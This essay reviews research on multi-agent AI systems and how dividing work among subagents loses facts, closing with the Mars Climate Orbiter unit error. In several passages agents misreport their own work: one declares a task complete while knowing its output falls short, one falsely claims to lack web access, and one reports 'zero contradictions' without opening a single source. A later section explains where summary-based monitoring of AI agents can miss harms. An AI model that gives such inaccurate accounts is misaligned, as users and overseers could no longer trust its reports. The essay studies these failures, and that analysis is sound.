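In HiddenBench and similar experiments, researchers decide which agent gets which facts, but in ordinary use the main agent decides whether and how to divide a task. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this with three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude Opus 5, and Moonshot AI's Kimi Code running Kimi K3. Each agent attempted 354 tasks once with subagents on and once with them off, for a total of 2,124 runs. The prompts and time limits were the same in both modes.

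### Results with subagents on and off

The tasks came from five benchmarks. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent fully solved, first without subagents and then with them.

| Benchmark | What the agent must do | Tasks | Codex | Claude Code | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix one reported problem in an existing project | 100 | 71.0 → 71.0 | 83.0 → 59.0 | 77.0 → 59.0 |
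| RepoZero | Rewrite code in another programming language | 150 | 40.0 → 40.7 | 42.7 → 26.7 | 37.3 → 38.7 |
| NL2Repo | Build a whole project from a written description | 26 | 34.6 → 57.7 | 57.7 → 65.4 | 57.7 → 46.2 |
| ProgramBench | Rebuild a program from its manual and a working copy | 50 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| LoopsBench | Carry out a long series of dependent changes | 28 | 21.4 → 25.0 | 7.1 → 21.4 | 25.0 → 25.0 |

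On SWE-bench Verified, which has the smallest tasks, subagents sharply lowered the scores of Claude Code and Kimi Code and left Codex's total unchanged. On LoopsBench, which has the largest, Claude Code's score tripled, but only from two solved tasks to six. Even if subagents had no effect, four changed results would all go the same way one time in eight. The share of individual tests passed on LoopsBench is better evidence of a benefit, because it rose for all three agents, by between 2.9 and 6.0 points.

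Across all five benchmarks, Codex solved eight more tasks with subagents than without them, while Kimi Code solved 19 fewer and Claude Code 42 fewer. Only the two declines are statistically significant. Token use with subagents was 1.41 times higher for Claude Code and 3.31 times higher for Codex, with Kimi Code in between. Average running time also rose in 14 of the 15 combinations of agent and benchmark, despite the parallel work.

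These totals combine gains and losses. Across the three agents, there were 366 cases where an agent solved a task in both modes, 99 where it did so only without subagents, and 46 where it did so only with them. Some of these differences are luck, since each agent tried each task only once per mode. Codex, for example, solved nine SWE-bench tasks only with subagents and nine others only without them. The 99 cases are about 9% of the 1,062 pairs of runs. That is a rough upper limit on how often subagents made an agent fail a task it would otherwise have solved, and lost interactions could explain only part of those failures.

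### What went wrong in the runs with subagents

Three annotators then looked for coordination problems in the 1,062 runs with subagents. Two of them read each run independently, alongside the same agent's run without subagents and the test results for both. Their agreement was fairly good, with a kappa of 0.77 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). The annotators found 804 instances of 28 kinds of problem in 650 runs. The table lists the most common kinds and the ones closest to a lost interaction.

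| Problem | Instances | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The main agent uses up its time or tokens on too many subagents | 154 | 19.2% |
| A subagent stops before it has finished | 128 | 15.9% |
| One agent overwrites a deliverable another has produced | 120 | 14.9% |
| One agent's leftover files or settings affect another | 54 | 6.7% |
| Two agents edit the same file at once | 42 | 5.2% |
| Nobody takes over the work of a failed subagent | 42 | 5.2% |
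| A brief leaves out a requirement | 23 | 2.9% |
| The main agent declares the task complete without checking the whole | 18 | 2.2% |
| A necessary part, or the final assembly, has no owner | 16 | 2.0% |
| Agents build connected parts without agreeing how they connect | 5 | 0.6% |
| A handoff loses information | 1 | 0.1% |

Some of the runs in which annotators found a problem passed every test, and the same agents failed 597 times without subagents, so the 650 above is not a count of failures caused by subagents. The number of runs with subagents that didn't solve their task is also 650, which may be a coincidence.

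The most common problems are scheduling failures. In one ProgramBench run, Kimi Code had 40 minutes to rebuild a tool for processing biological sequences. It wrote the shared code, assigned 22 commands to 20 subagents, and waited for all of them to finish, assuming they had two hours. It never got to combine or test the results. The command for transforming sequences was missing, and the program passed 92 of 440 tests. In another run, Kimi Code sent 17 subagents to investigate how a program behaved but assigned none of them to write a replacement. Time ran out while it was still planning the code.

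Overwriting, by contrast, is an interaction. Each agent's version of a file may work alone, but the agents cause harm by sharing a folder. In one Codex run, the main agent had written and built a set of files when a subagent replaced two of them with versions that assumed a different layout. The main agent noticed, reconciled the two designs and passed the official test. An overwrite can ruin a project, but it leaves evidence in the file system, unlike the forgotten link between the cheap tool and the invoicing system.

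A few cases come closer to the subscription example:

- **No owner.** Kimi Code had to rebuild a package called verifiers. It gave five subagents the parsers, the utilities, the documentation, the example environments and a mock client. Nobody got the core module that all of these relied on. One subagent reported that missing classes made a full test impossible, but the submitted package still lacked them and passed no tests.
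- **No contract.** In a file-handling library, one Kimi Code subagent wrote a function that returned a file's permissions as a number. Another wrote tests that expected text such as "755". Nine tests failed when the main agent first ran everything together, and it had to fix the mismatches.
- **An incomplete brief.** A debugging package had to make certain information available when another program imported it. The subagent responsible for that file never received this requirement and returned the file unchanged. The package passed all its tests anyway.

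If we count only missing contracts and lossy handoffs, lost interactions make up six of the 804 instances, or 0.7%. Adding incomplete briefs, missing owners and unchecked completion brings the count to 63, or about 8%. Including every kind of interference with shared files and settings would add another 267, about a third of all instances. The share of trouble we attribute to interactions therefore depends heavily on whether we count this interference.

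### Whether annotators and tests could have seen more

The count may be low partly because annotators missed some lossy handoffs. A log shows when a file is overwritten, but not when an agent fails to connect two facts. To spot a lossy handoff, an annotator has to know what the subagent read, what it left out and why the omission mattered to another agent. The annotators had the subagents' full logs, and could compare them with the run without subagents to find missed facts. But on hard LoopsBench tasks Claude Code started an average of 134 subagents per run, and annotators probably couldn't check every possible connection among them.

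The tests have gaps too, as the debugging package shows. In a similar case, Kimi Code used four subagents to translate a package, then compared only the normal output and exit codes with the original's. It declared the task complete even though it had identified that its error messages were simpler than they should have been.

Agents can also run out of time before the main agent combines the parts, which hides any mismatches between them. Two of the three most common problems involve unfinished work, so fixing the schedules might reveal more mismatches.

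But there are reasons to think the count really is low for this kind of work. The subagents often shared a folder, so one could open another's file to see what a function returned. This made them less likely to misunderstand each other's code, although it also made it easier to overwrite. The main agent could also run the combined program, which is how it found the nine failures in the file-handling library. I expect lost interactions to be more common where subagents return only summaries and nobody can run the result.

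Subagents also helped by checking assumptions. Li and colleagues examined 131 pairs of runs in which the run with subagents passed more tests or finished much sooner. In one set of security exercises, a Codex subagent worked out a mathematical detail needed to recover a secret key from two badly made signatures. The main agent used it to make its own method more general and passed every check, while the run without subagents failed. In another case, the main agent and a subagent each built a replacement for a game program. The main agent combined the subagent's map with its own communication code and passed 292 of 391 tests, compared with none in the run without subagents. In both cases, the main agent received the useful result in time and was able to use it.

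### Pairs of agents in separate workspaces

In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of agents related programming jobs. Each agent had its own copy of a project and a description of one feature to add. It could send messages to its partner but couldn't see the partner's description or code. The researchers then merged the two sets of changes and ran the tests for both features. For comparison, they had a single agent add both features.

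GPT-5 completed 315 of the 652 tasks alone and 183 in pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 307 alone and 168 in pairs, and MiniMax-M2 completed 236 alone and 91 in pairs. Two weaker Qwen models also did worse in pairs. This is close to the comparison we want, because each task's two features stay the same and the main change is whether one context contains both. But these models are about a year old, and the tasks are far from typical. Khatua and colleagues chose features that touch the same code, and in 77.3% of the tasks even the reference solutions conflict when merged.

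Letting agents message each other barely helped, and GPT-5 pairs succeeded 27.9% of the time with or without messages. More of the changes could be merged directly when agents exchanged messages, but a simple rule that kept both agents' edits recovered about as many successes in pairs that couldn't communicate. Agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, mostly about who would edit which lines.

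In one pair, each agent had to add an option to the same function, which groups a list by a value such as city. The first option controlled whether "CA" and "ca" counted as the same value, and the second reversed the order of the groups. The agents exchanged ten messages totaling more than 3,000 words, mostly about line numbers. The first agent mentioned that the function should ignore capitalization by default. The second later reported that its version distinguished capitals by default, and neither noticed the conflict. Khatua and colleagues say the agents agreed on where to edit but not on what the code should do.

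The instructions probably encouraged this, because they focused on preventing merge conflicts by dividing files into exact ranges of lines and included much less about agreeing on behaviour. An agent could follow them carefully and still produce incompatible code. Khatua and colleagues tried to improve the prompt and reported only marginal gains, but the final version still concentrated on avoiding overlapping edits.

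In other pairs, the code merged without conflicts but the program was still wrong. Two agents agreed that one would correct an image's rotation before the other cropped it. Both expected no conflict, but the rotation step was missing from the merged code. In a different task, one agent announced that it had changed a function to accept several files instead of one. Its partner kept writing code for a single file, and the combined program tried to open a list as though it were a file name.

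Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs to find the underlying causes. In 42%, one agent had clearly explained what it was doing, but its partner acted as if it hadn't. In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised, and in 26% communication broke down, for example because a question went unanswered. The largest group of failures differs from those in HiddenBench, where agents mostly failed to mention their facts but could use them once somebody mentioned them. A short fact about a blocked tunnel is easier to act on than a description of code the agent reading it can't open.

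A test on 46 tasks suggests that larger groups of agents succeed less often. The success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each extra agent also adds a feature that must pass, some decline would happen even without interactions. Assuming every feature had the same independent chance of success, the two-agent result would predict 57% for three agents and 47% for four. The actual decline was steeper, as we would expect if the features interfered with each other, but the sample is too small to be sure.

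### Coding tasks and research tasks

Yuan and colleagues compared a single agent with three existing methods for dividing work among agents, as well as their own. Their method starts a subagent only where it predicts a bridge edge, a dependency that is the sole link between two parts of the work. It also lets each agent look up the others' results when it needs them. These are the scores with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, out of 100:

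| Benchmark | One agent | Three existing methods | Yuan and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 76.7 | 67.5–71.5 | 75.5 |
| NL2Repo (building a project) | 48.7 | 41.0–47.4 | 49.2 |
| Deep Research Bench II (research reports) | 51.5 | 48.4–54.4 | 55.2 |
| AgentIF-OneDay (everyday tasks) | 53.6 | 52.7–65.9 | 71.8 |

All three existing methods did worse than one agent on both coding benchmarks, but two of them did better on research and everyday tasks. The pattern was similar with another model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Yuan and colleagues explain the difference by arguing that a step in a coding task often depends on several much earlier steps, while most steps in an everyday task depend on the ones just before.

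When Yuan and colleagues examined low-scoring runs, they found that groups of agents on coding tasks were especially prone to deadlock, where each agent waits for something that another can't supply. Single agents on research and everyday tasks more often stopped before they had finished. A deadlock comes from a dependency between the parts, but it is hard to miss because it stops the work. The lower coding scores therefore don't show that the agents produced parts that looked sound but failed when combined.

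The two studies also report conflicting results on NL2Repo. With subagents, Codex and Claude Code both passed a larger share of tests and fully solved more projects. One possible reason is that these agents decide when to delegate, using tools their models may have trained with. But Li and colleagues used only 26 of the benchmark's tasks, and Kimi Code did worse with subagents, so I wouldn't put much weight on the difference.

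Yuan and colleagues' most useful test for the question of lost interactions was to stop subagents from retrieving one another's results. The rest of the method stayed the same. On AgentIF-OneDay, the scores with DeepSeek-V4-Pro were as follows:

| Maximum number of agents | With retrieval | Without retrieval | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62.46 | 62.42 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 69.27 | 63.10 | 6.17 |
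| 4 | 71.80 | 66.22 | 5.58 |
| 5 | 67.32 | 59.15 | 8.17 |
| 6 | 64.02 | 53.50 | 10.52 |

Losing retrieval made no difference with two agents, but with six it lowered the score by more than ten points, to that of a single agent. The results of one part evidently mattered to the others, and mattered more when the work was divided into more pieces. With four agents, losing retrieval also raised input tokens from 185 million to 237 million, so subagents may have been repeating each other's work.

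The effect was weaker on research reports. Without retrieval, the score fell from 55.2 to 53.5 with four agents but was slightly higher with two or five. A report can often cover its topics one by one, so a missing result from another subagent may do little harm. The scoring may also fail to reflect the harm, because graders checked each report against a list of separate points, and a contradiction between two sections would lower the score only if one of those points covered it.

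### Error amplification

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) report what sounds like a much larger effect in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested 260 combinations of model, benchmark and arrangement of agents, giving one agent the same total token budget as several. They report that errors grew by a factor of 17.2 when agents worked independently and a final step joined their outputs without comparing them, and by a factor of 4.4 when a main agent directed the others and checked their work.

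Kim and colleagues define the measure behind the figures of 17.2 and 4.4 as the extra computing work that arises from coordination failures, which they estimate from the tokens in the agents' logs. The figures don't compare numbers of wrong answers. A single agent failed 53.4% of the time on average, so 17.2 times as many failures would be impossible. Kim and colleagues also calculate the ordinary ratio of failure rates, and put it at about 1.1 to 1.3. Their overall averages give a ratio of 1.18 for independent agents, which failed 63.0% of the time, and 1.01 for agents with a main agent, which failed 53.7% of the time.

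The larger measure also had no significant effect on performance by itself once Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of the systems. They give each arrangement a single value for all six benchmarks, so we can't use the measure to identify which tasks are most likely to lose an interaction.

The effect of using several agents depended on the benchmark. On questions about company finances, the average score rose from 34.9% with one agent to 63.1% with a main agent and subagents. One subagent could read the news, another could read the company's official filings, and a third could look at its operations. On PlanCraft, which involves making objects in the game Minecraft, the score fell from 56.8% with one agent to 28.2% with a main agent and subagents, and to 17.0% with independent agents. In one example, a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and made the object in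 three steps. A group assigned one agent to the recipe, one to the inventory and one to the crafting, although only the crafting needed doing. The group wasted its limited budget on messages, so it could fail without any hidden conflict between the parts.

Kim and colleagues also sorted errors by type. The closest to a lost interaction is context omission, where an agent fails to use something that the work has already established. Its rate was 15.8% to 25.2% with a single agent, 24.1% with independent agents and 8.3% with a main agent directing the others. Dividing the work therefore didn't make such omissions more common when the main agent combined and checked the results.

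Independent agents had a rate of zero in a different category, coordination failure, because they don't coordinate. Kim and colleagues define this category by misread messages, conflicting assignments and agents falling out of step. The outputs of independent agents can still contradict each other, and the system makes no attempt to find such conflicts, so the zero rate doesn't show that the outputs were consistent.

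The study's most reliable finding is that extra agents bring little benefit once a single agent solves more than about 45% of the tasks. Li and colleagues' results on two benchmarks fit this. On SWE-bench Verified, single agents solved at least 71% of the tasks and gained nothing from subagents. On LoopsBench, they solved at most 25%, and two of the three improved with subagents. Claude Code on NL2Repo is an exception, as its score rose from 57.7% to 65.4% with subagents.

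### Reviewing a code change in pieces

The same question arises when agents divide up a code review. A reviewer who sees one file at a time can't tell whether other files still call a function that the change removes. The model skipped this check in the Element Web run. The most direct test would give reviewers the same changes, either file by file or whole, and count the faults they find. The nearest studies instead vary how much surrounding code the reviewer can see.

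*Improving LLM-Based Go Code Review through Issue-List Generation and Context Augmentation* (2026) argues that a useful review often needs more than the changed lines. It compares three kinds of added context: code next to the change, code connected to it through the program's structure, and code that looks similar. Only the second is designed to follow a dependency into another file. A search for similar code could easily miss a caller that looks nothing like the function it calls.

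Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review*, make the same criticism of tools that review isolated snippets. They built a system for a company with nearly 400 million daily users, and it did twice as well as standard language models on code changes that had caused real faults. But it also used several reviewers with different roles and a filter for false alarms, so the improvement can't be attributed to wider context alone.

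More context can also make a review worse. In the case studies in *AACR-Bench* (2026), irrelevant code retrieved by a search was a significant cause of incorrect comments. A fair comparison would therefore need to count false alarms as well as missed faults. CooperBench could supply suitable material, since it contains pairs of changes that merge without a conflict but then fail their tests. Researchers could show one group of reviewers each change separately and another group both together, and see which group finds the fault.

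## Failures recorded in agent systems in use

The log of a run can show which missing fact made a divided system do worse, because it records what each agent read and what it sent to the others. A lower benchmark score shows only that the system did worse. Cemri, Pan and colleagues collected 1,642 logs from seven open-source systems for *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). Two of the systems, ChatDev and MetaGPT, imitate a software company, with agents in roles such as programmer and tester. In another, a supervisor directs separate agents for services such as email, music and the phone.

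Developers can install and use most of these systems. The logs, however, record their work on tasks that the researchers chose from benchmarks in programming, mathematics and general assistance, rather than on problems that someone needed solved.

### Labelling the logs

Six experts read 150 logs, which averaged more than 15,000 lines each, and described what went wrong without using fixed categories. This took each expert over 20 hours and led to a list of 14 failure modes, called MAST. Three annotators then labelled five logs at a time, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. After three rounds their agreement reached a kappa of 0.88, which is high, but it was measured on only a few logs and between people who had just settled the definitions together.

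OpenAI's o1 model labelled the full collection. Its labels agreed with the experts' with a kappa of 0.77. It found 77% of the problems the experts had marked, and they had marked 83% of the problems it reported.

| Failure mode | Category | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An agent repeats finished steps | System design | 15.7% |
| An agent's action doesn't match its reasoning | Between agents | 13.2% |
| An agent doesn't recognise when to stop | System design | 12.4% |
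| An agent violates the task's requirements | System design | 11.8% |
| A check gives the wrong verdict | Verification | 9.1% |
| A check is missing or incomplete | Verification | 8.2% |
| The work drifts away from the task | Between agents | 7.4% |
| An agent doesn't ask for clarification | Between agents | 6.8% |
| The run ends too early | Verification | 6.2% |
| An agent loses part of the conversation history | System design | 2.8% |
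| The conversation restarts unexpectedly | Between agents | 2.2% |
| An agent ignores another's input | Between agents | 1.9% |
| An agent departs from its role | System design | 1.5% |
| An agent withholds information | Between agents | 0.85% |

System design accounts for 44.2% of the problems found, failures between agents for 32.3% and verification for 23.5%. These shares add up to 100%, so they are proportions of problems, not of runs.

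### How many of these are lost interactions

In one log, a supervisor told the phone agent to log in with the user's email address and a password. The phone agent opened the documentation, which said that the username was the account's phone number, but it tried the email address anyway. When the login failed, it told the supervisor that the credentials were wrong and asked for the correct ones. It never mentioned the phone number, and the supervisor never asked what kind of username the service expected. The supervisor had the user's contact details and the phone agent had the username rule, but no agent combined the two, and the task failed after repeated attempts.

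The whole "between agents" category is far larger than the share of lost interactions, because its largest part is agents acting against their own reasoning, which a single agent can do too. Withheld information and ignored input together make up 2.75% of the problems. Adding failures to ask for clarification brings the figure to about 10%, and adding lost or restarted conversations brings it to about 15%. The narrowest count was also small in Li and colleagues' taxonomy of coding agents.

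The narrow count of withheld or ignored information is also the most likely to be too low, since an omission is harder to spot in a log than a repeated step. Cemri and colleagues report o1's overall miss rate but not its miss rate for these cases. If o1 caught every other problem but only one in ten of these cases, their true share would be about 22% instead of 2.75%. Cemri and colleagues also warn that withheld information, ignored input and lost history can look alike in a log, so some cases may be mislabeled.

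None of the 14 modes covers an interaction that no agent was assigned to look for. In the subscription review, if no agent opens the settings page that links the cheap tool to the invoicing system, the log contains nothing for an annotator to mark.

A good test of the whole could still reveal the problem, but the tests in these systems were often shallow. ChatDev wrote a chess program that passed review because the code compiled, although no agent had checked it against the rules of chess. Many checking agents did little more than confirm that code compiled or look for comments marking unfinished work, even when prompted to be thorough. When Cemri and colleagues added a check against the task's overall goal, ChatDev's success rate rose by 15.6%.

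They suggest that agents fail to work out what other agents need to know, which is also how Li and colleagues explained the HiddenBench results. Better models might do this better, and the models tested in MAST are old. They were mainly GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and some runs used a seven-billion-parameter version of CodeLlama.

### Logs from newer agents

Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, studied more than 2,500 runs with much newer agents, including Claude Code with Opus 5 and Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent had its own files and tools and could communicate with the others only by message. The agents worked for different people or organisations. Some of these had conflicting interests, such as a buyer and a seller, but 374 of the 488 scenarios were cooperative.

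In the legal scenarios, a lead agent had to prepare a document using files that its colleagues held. It could list the other agents and what they offered. When the task named the colleague with the missing file, the lead usually made contact, but when the task didn't mention the gap, it often contacted nobody. One lead agent on an antitrust case wrote that it hadn't reviewed an expert's report or a sales spreadsheet because nobody had provided them, although colleagues it had never contacted had both files.

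This case resembles the subscription review more closely than most of MAST's cases do. The missing fact is somewhere in the system, and the agent that needs it can request it but has no indication that there is anything to request. The final document includes a reason for the gap, which makes the omission look like a limit of the evidence.

Asking a colleague didn't always solve the problem, because lead agents often submitted their work before the colleague had replied. They did so more often in larger teams. In a security scenario, one agent had the right information and named the correct computer in its written account, but entered a decoy in the field for the machine to isolate.

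Shekkizhar and colleagues found no run in which an agent went back to a source unprompted to check another agent's factual claim. One lead agent accepted another agent's quotations from websites and reported "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions" without opening any of the sites. In another case, an agent could have fetched web pages through its command line, but said it had no web access because its browser tool was off. The other agents accepted this and stopped trying.

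Agents sometimes noticed a contradiction and then handled it badly. A shopping agent saw that a merchant's claim of an 18-day wait conflicted with a warehouse list showing the item in stock, but gave up on the purchase instead of challenging the merchant. A step that lists conflicts would not have helped here, because the agent had already found this one.

The scoring missed many of these failures. The graders gave legal documents credit for each criterion they met, and longer documents tended to score higher, so a lead agent that contacted no other agents could still score well. Shekkizhar and colleagues don't estimate how common each failure is. They designed the scenarios so that no agent could finish alone, and relied largely on automated labelling. Their results therefore show that current agents still lose information this way, but not whether they do so more or less often than the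 agents in MAST.

### Problems in successful runs

MAST doesn't establish which of the problems in a log changed the result. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compares 3,211 failed debates with 500 successful ones. The agents ran on open-weight models and debated questions in fields such as medicine and finance. In each debate, all the agents worked on the same question, so the study isn't evidence about divided tasks, but the comparison helps interpret the other counts.

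Of the successful debates, 91.2% also contained at least one error. Reasoning errors appeared in 35% of the failed debates and 35% of the successful ones. The two groups differed most in how often the agents kept a wrong interpretation of the question after a chance to correct it, which happened in 60% of the failed debates and 8% of the successful ones.

Pitre and colleagues report that 94.9% of the failed debates included a failure to recover from an error. This figure is less informative than it sounds, because a debate that ends with a wrong answer has, almost by definition, failed to correct the error that led to it.

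In comparisons of system designs, letting agents retrieve evidence lowered the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on questions that require connecting several facts. Increasing the group from three agents to seven didn't significantly lower the failure rate, and groups of seven dropped correct answers with only minority support more often than groups of three did. Those answers were already in the conversation, so the groups lost them when combining the agents' contributions.

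### Two developers' advice in June 2025

In June 2025, two companies that build agents published seemingly conflicting accounts of what works. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, concluded in a post titled "Don't Build Multi-Agents" that running several agents in collaboration "only results in fragile systems" (quoted in Floyd, *Your Multi-Agent System Is an Org Chart*).

Cognition's example is a clone of Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird flies between pipes. The main agent asks one subagent for the background and another for the bird. In the version retold in *Cognition / Devin*, the first subagent misunderstands its task and builds scenery in the style of Super Mario Bros. The second builds a bird that doesn't suit the game either, and the main agent has to combine the two.

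Floyd points out that giving both subagents the full task also fails, though less obviously. Neither subagent can see the other's work, so they can follow the same instructions and still choose different visual styles. In an interview, *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), Cognition's co-founder Walden Yan compared passing context between agents to a game of telephone.

LangChain's *How and when to build multi-agent systems* quotes Cognition's summary of the problem: "Actions carry implicit decisions, and conflicting decisions carry bad results." This differs from withholding a fact. The phone agent had read the rule about usernames and could have passed it on, but a subagent that draws a background may not notice that it has chosen a style. Asking it to report everything it knows might not reveal that choice, so someone has to look at both products together.

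Anthropic's account was more favourable. Its research feature has a lead agent that sends subagents to search different aspects of a question at the same time. According to ZenML's *Building production multi-agent research systems with Claude*, this system outperformed a single agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal research tests, a relative gain that would raise a score of 40 to about 76. The amount of text the agents processed explained 80% of the variation in performance, so much of the benefit may have come from searching more rather than from dividing the search. Anthropic wrote in *How We Built Our Multi-Agent Research System* that the gains were greatest on questions with several independent directions to pursue, and that tasks with many dependencies between agents were a poor fit.

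The two companies were mostly describing different work. LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, argued that reading is easier to divide than writing, because agents that write at the same time can produce incompatible results. In Anthropic's system, subagents did the reading and a single agent wrote the final report.

This is sensible advice about conflicting decisions, but it doesn't protect against lost facts. In the subscription review, all three subagents only read, so they can't produce incompatible files. The recommendation is still wrong if none of them reports the link between the two tools.

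### What the two companies have done since

Anthropic's undated guide *Building multi-agent systems* advises developers to divide work by the context it requires rather than by type of activity. For example, it recommends that the agent that writes a feature also write its tests, because its context already includes the reasons for each choice. When Anthropic assigned planning, implementation, testing and review to separate agents in one experiment, the agents used more tokens on coordination than on the work itself. The company also describes teams that spent months building elaborate systems before finding that a better prompt for a single agent worked just as well.

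The guide recommends separate agents for research on different markets, for components with a clearly defined interface, and for tests that don't require knowing how the product was built. It recommends giving closely connected components to one agent. Like Yuan and colleagues' rule about bridge edges, this advice works only if someone knows where the connections are.

One of the guide's examples shows how that can go wrong. A customer reports a faulty product, and a subagent looks up the order. The full record has more than 2,000 tokens of order details, past purchases and shipping information, but the support agent receives only the order's status and date, which keeps its context clear for the technical diagnosis. Suppose the fault comes from using the product with an older accessory the customer bought last year. The summary leaves out the record of that purchase, and nobody could know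 it was relevant before the diagnosis began.

Cognition changed course more visibly in March 2026, when it introduced a feature that lets one Devin manage others. In Cognition's *Devin can now Manage Devins* (2026), the main Devin divides the task, assigns the pieces, resolves conflicts and compiles the results. Each of the others works on its own virtual machine and tests its own changes. The main Devin can also read their full records, which removes one of the limits Cognition had objected to in 2025. Cognition presents this access mainly as a way to divide the next task better, so it isn't clear how often the main Devin uses the records to check the current one.

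Most of the uses Cognition suggests are tasks whose parts have little to do with each other, such as testing each page of an application or replacing one set of icons with another. The security audit is an exception. Cognition suggests one session per service or package, each looking for vulnerabilities, outdated software and licence problems. These sessions should find flaws within a service, but could miss one that arises because the service accepts any request from a second service, which accepts requests from the public. An agent that sees only one of the two services might consider that service's behaviour reasonable.

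In April 2026, Cognition wrote that "a narrower class works", in which several agents contribute ideas but only one makes changes. A separate reviewer fits that description well, but the managed Devins fit it less easily because they can all edit code at once. ZenML's *Multi-agent systems in production code generation and review at scale* reports that the reviewer found an average of two bugs per proposed code change, 58% of them severe. The second agent therefore catches bugs the first one missed, but these figures don't measure how many bugs both missed, or whether any of the bugs arose from the interaction between two parts of the work.

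Both companies sell agents and choose which results to publish, and neither has published how often its merged results omit an important connection. They may not know, because customers will complain about a program that crashes but have no obvious reason to complain about a plausible research report that is missing a connection.

### Large teams whose combined work can be tested

The C compiler that sixteen agents built for Anthropic faced an unusually demanding test, because it had to produce a working version of Linux. A conflict between two parts of the compiler would stop Linux from starting, even if a summary left the conflict out.

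Such a test can cover many interactions without engineers having to list them or suspect particular files beforehand. Suppose two source files fail only when the new compiler handles both. If engineers compile a random half of the files with the new compiler and the rest with the trusted one, the new compiler handles both files about one time in four. After ten random selections, there is a 94% chance that at least one selection included both. For a fault that requires three particular files, the chance is 74%.

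The agents also could not divide the debugging until the test showed which files were failing. The test probably explains much of the project's success, but nobody ran the same team without it.

A proof checker does a similar job in mathematics. In the tensor network project, where agents turned a branch of physics into formal proofs, an agent could use another's result only exactly as stated. If the result required an extra condition, the checker would reject a proof that ignored it. A person still had to check whether the formal statement matched what the physicists meant, because the proof checker couldn't do that.

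Automatic checks also helped the agents in Shekkizhar and colleagues' runs. When a procedure compared two numerical results and reported a mismatch, the agents couldn't simply accept each other's claims. Most research reports and business recommendations have no comparable test, so success on a compiler or a proof is weak evidence of how many interactions the same agents would miss when writing them.

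### Monitoring through summaries of summaries

Anthropic has also divided the monitoring of AI agents. In 2025 it described hierarchical summarization for models that operate a computer. The method summarises each interaction and then summarises the summaries, to find harms that are visible only in aggregate. For example, one request to open an account on a website looks ordinary, but hundreds from the same customer may be preparation for spam.

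The second stage of this method is designed to look across the parts, which counters the usual risk of missing interactions when a task is divided. It should work well when the harmful pattern is repetition. If 400 summaries each mention a new account, the pattern is still visible even if half of them omit the website's name.

Summarizing each interaction separately and then reviewing the summaries together is less suited to detecting a harm that depends on two particular details. Suppose one interaction looks up when a person leaves work and another finds that person's route home. If the summaries mention only a search for office hours and a request for directions, without naming the person, the second stage cannot connect them unless it can reopen the original interactions.

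## Interface failures in engineered systems

Spacecraft engineers divided large projects among teams long before anyone divided a task among AI agents. When a mission fails, an official board usually reconstructs what each team had to deliver, what it knew and which tests it ran. The reports on a Mars orbiter lost in 1999 and a rocket lost in 1996 are detailed enough to show how an error got past every team.

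### Mars Climate Orbiter

Lockheed Martin Astronautics built the Mars Climate Orbiter for NASA and operated it from Denver, while NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) navigated it. The spacecraft cost $125 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mars Probe Lost Due to Simple Math Error*.

The orbiter controlled its orientation with spinning flywheels. Sunlight pushed unevenly on its single solar panel, which built up momentum in the flywheels, and small thrusters had to fire to remove it. Each firing also pushed the orbiter slightly off its path. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) describes how information about these pushes was supposed to reach the navigators:

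1. The orbiter sent data about each firing to Earth.
2. A ground program called SM_FORCES calculated the impulse, which is force multiplied by time, and wrote it to a file. A written interface specification required newton-seconds.
3. JPL's navigation software read the file, took the numbers to be newton-seconds and calculated the effect on the orbiter's path.

SM_FORCES wrote pound-force seconds instead. One pound of force is about 4.45 newtons, so a push of 4.45 newton-seconds appeared in the file as 1, and the navigation software underestimated every push by that factor.

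The navigation software met its specification and SM_FORCES didn't, so this isn't a pure case of sound parts failing in combination. But a number in a file looks the same in either unit, so someone had to compare the file with the specification or with the orbiter's actual motion to find the error.

The thrusters also fired 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected. Engineers had planned to turn the orbiter by 180 degrees every day so that the effects of sunlight would cancel out. They later decided that the turns were unnecessary and dropped them, but nobody told the navigators.

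NASA attributes the loss to the combination of frequent firings and the wrong unit. The navigators had aimed for a closest approach of 226 km above Mars, but the orbiter came within 57 km and needed at least 80 km to survive. If the error grew in proportion to the number of firings, the expected number would have brought the orbiter in only 12 to 17 km too low, at about 210 km. This rough estimate suggests that the wrong unit alone might have done no serious harm. Dropping the daily turns would also have been harmless if the navigators had received correct data about the firings.

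An end-to-end test could have checked both teams' work together by feeding a thruster firing of known strength into SM_FORCES and checking the path that the navigation software calculated. The investigators found no sign that anyone had run such a test. The staff had too little training in end-to-end testing and in recognising that SM_FORCES was critical to the mission. The navigators who flew the orbiter joined shortly before launch and took no part in testing the ground software.

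During the flight, the orbiter's own software also calculated the velocity changes, in the correct units, and sent them to Earth. The navigators didn't know about these figures until long after launch. Comparing them with the tracking data might have exposed the error.

Formatting errors kept the navigators from using the file for four months, but within a week of starting to use it in April 1999, they saw signs that it underestimated the pushes. They couldn't measure the discrepancy well, because tracking shows motion along the line to Earth and the thrust acted mostly across that line. They relied on email instead of the formal problem-reporting system, and nobody resolved the issue. An hour before arrival, the estimated altitude had fallen to as little as 110 km. The team discussed an emergency correction but had not prepared one.

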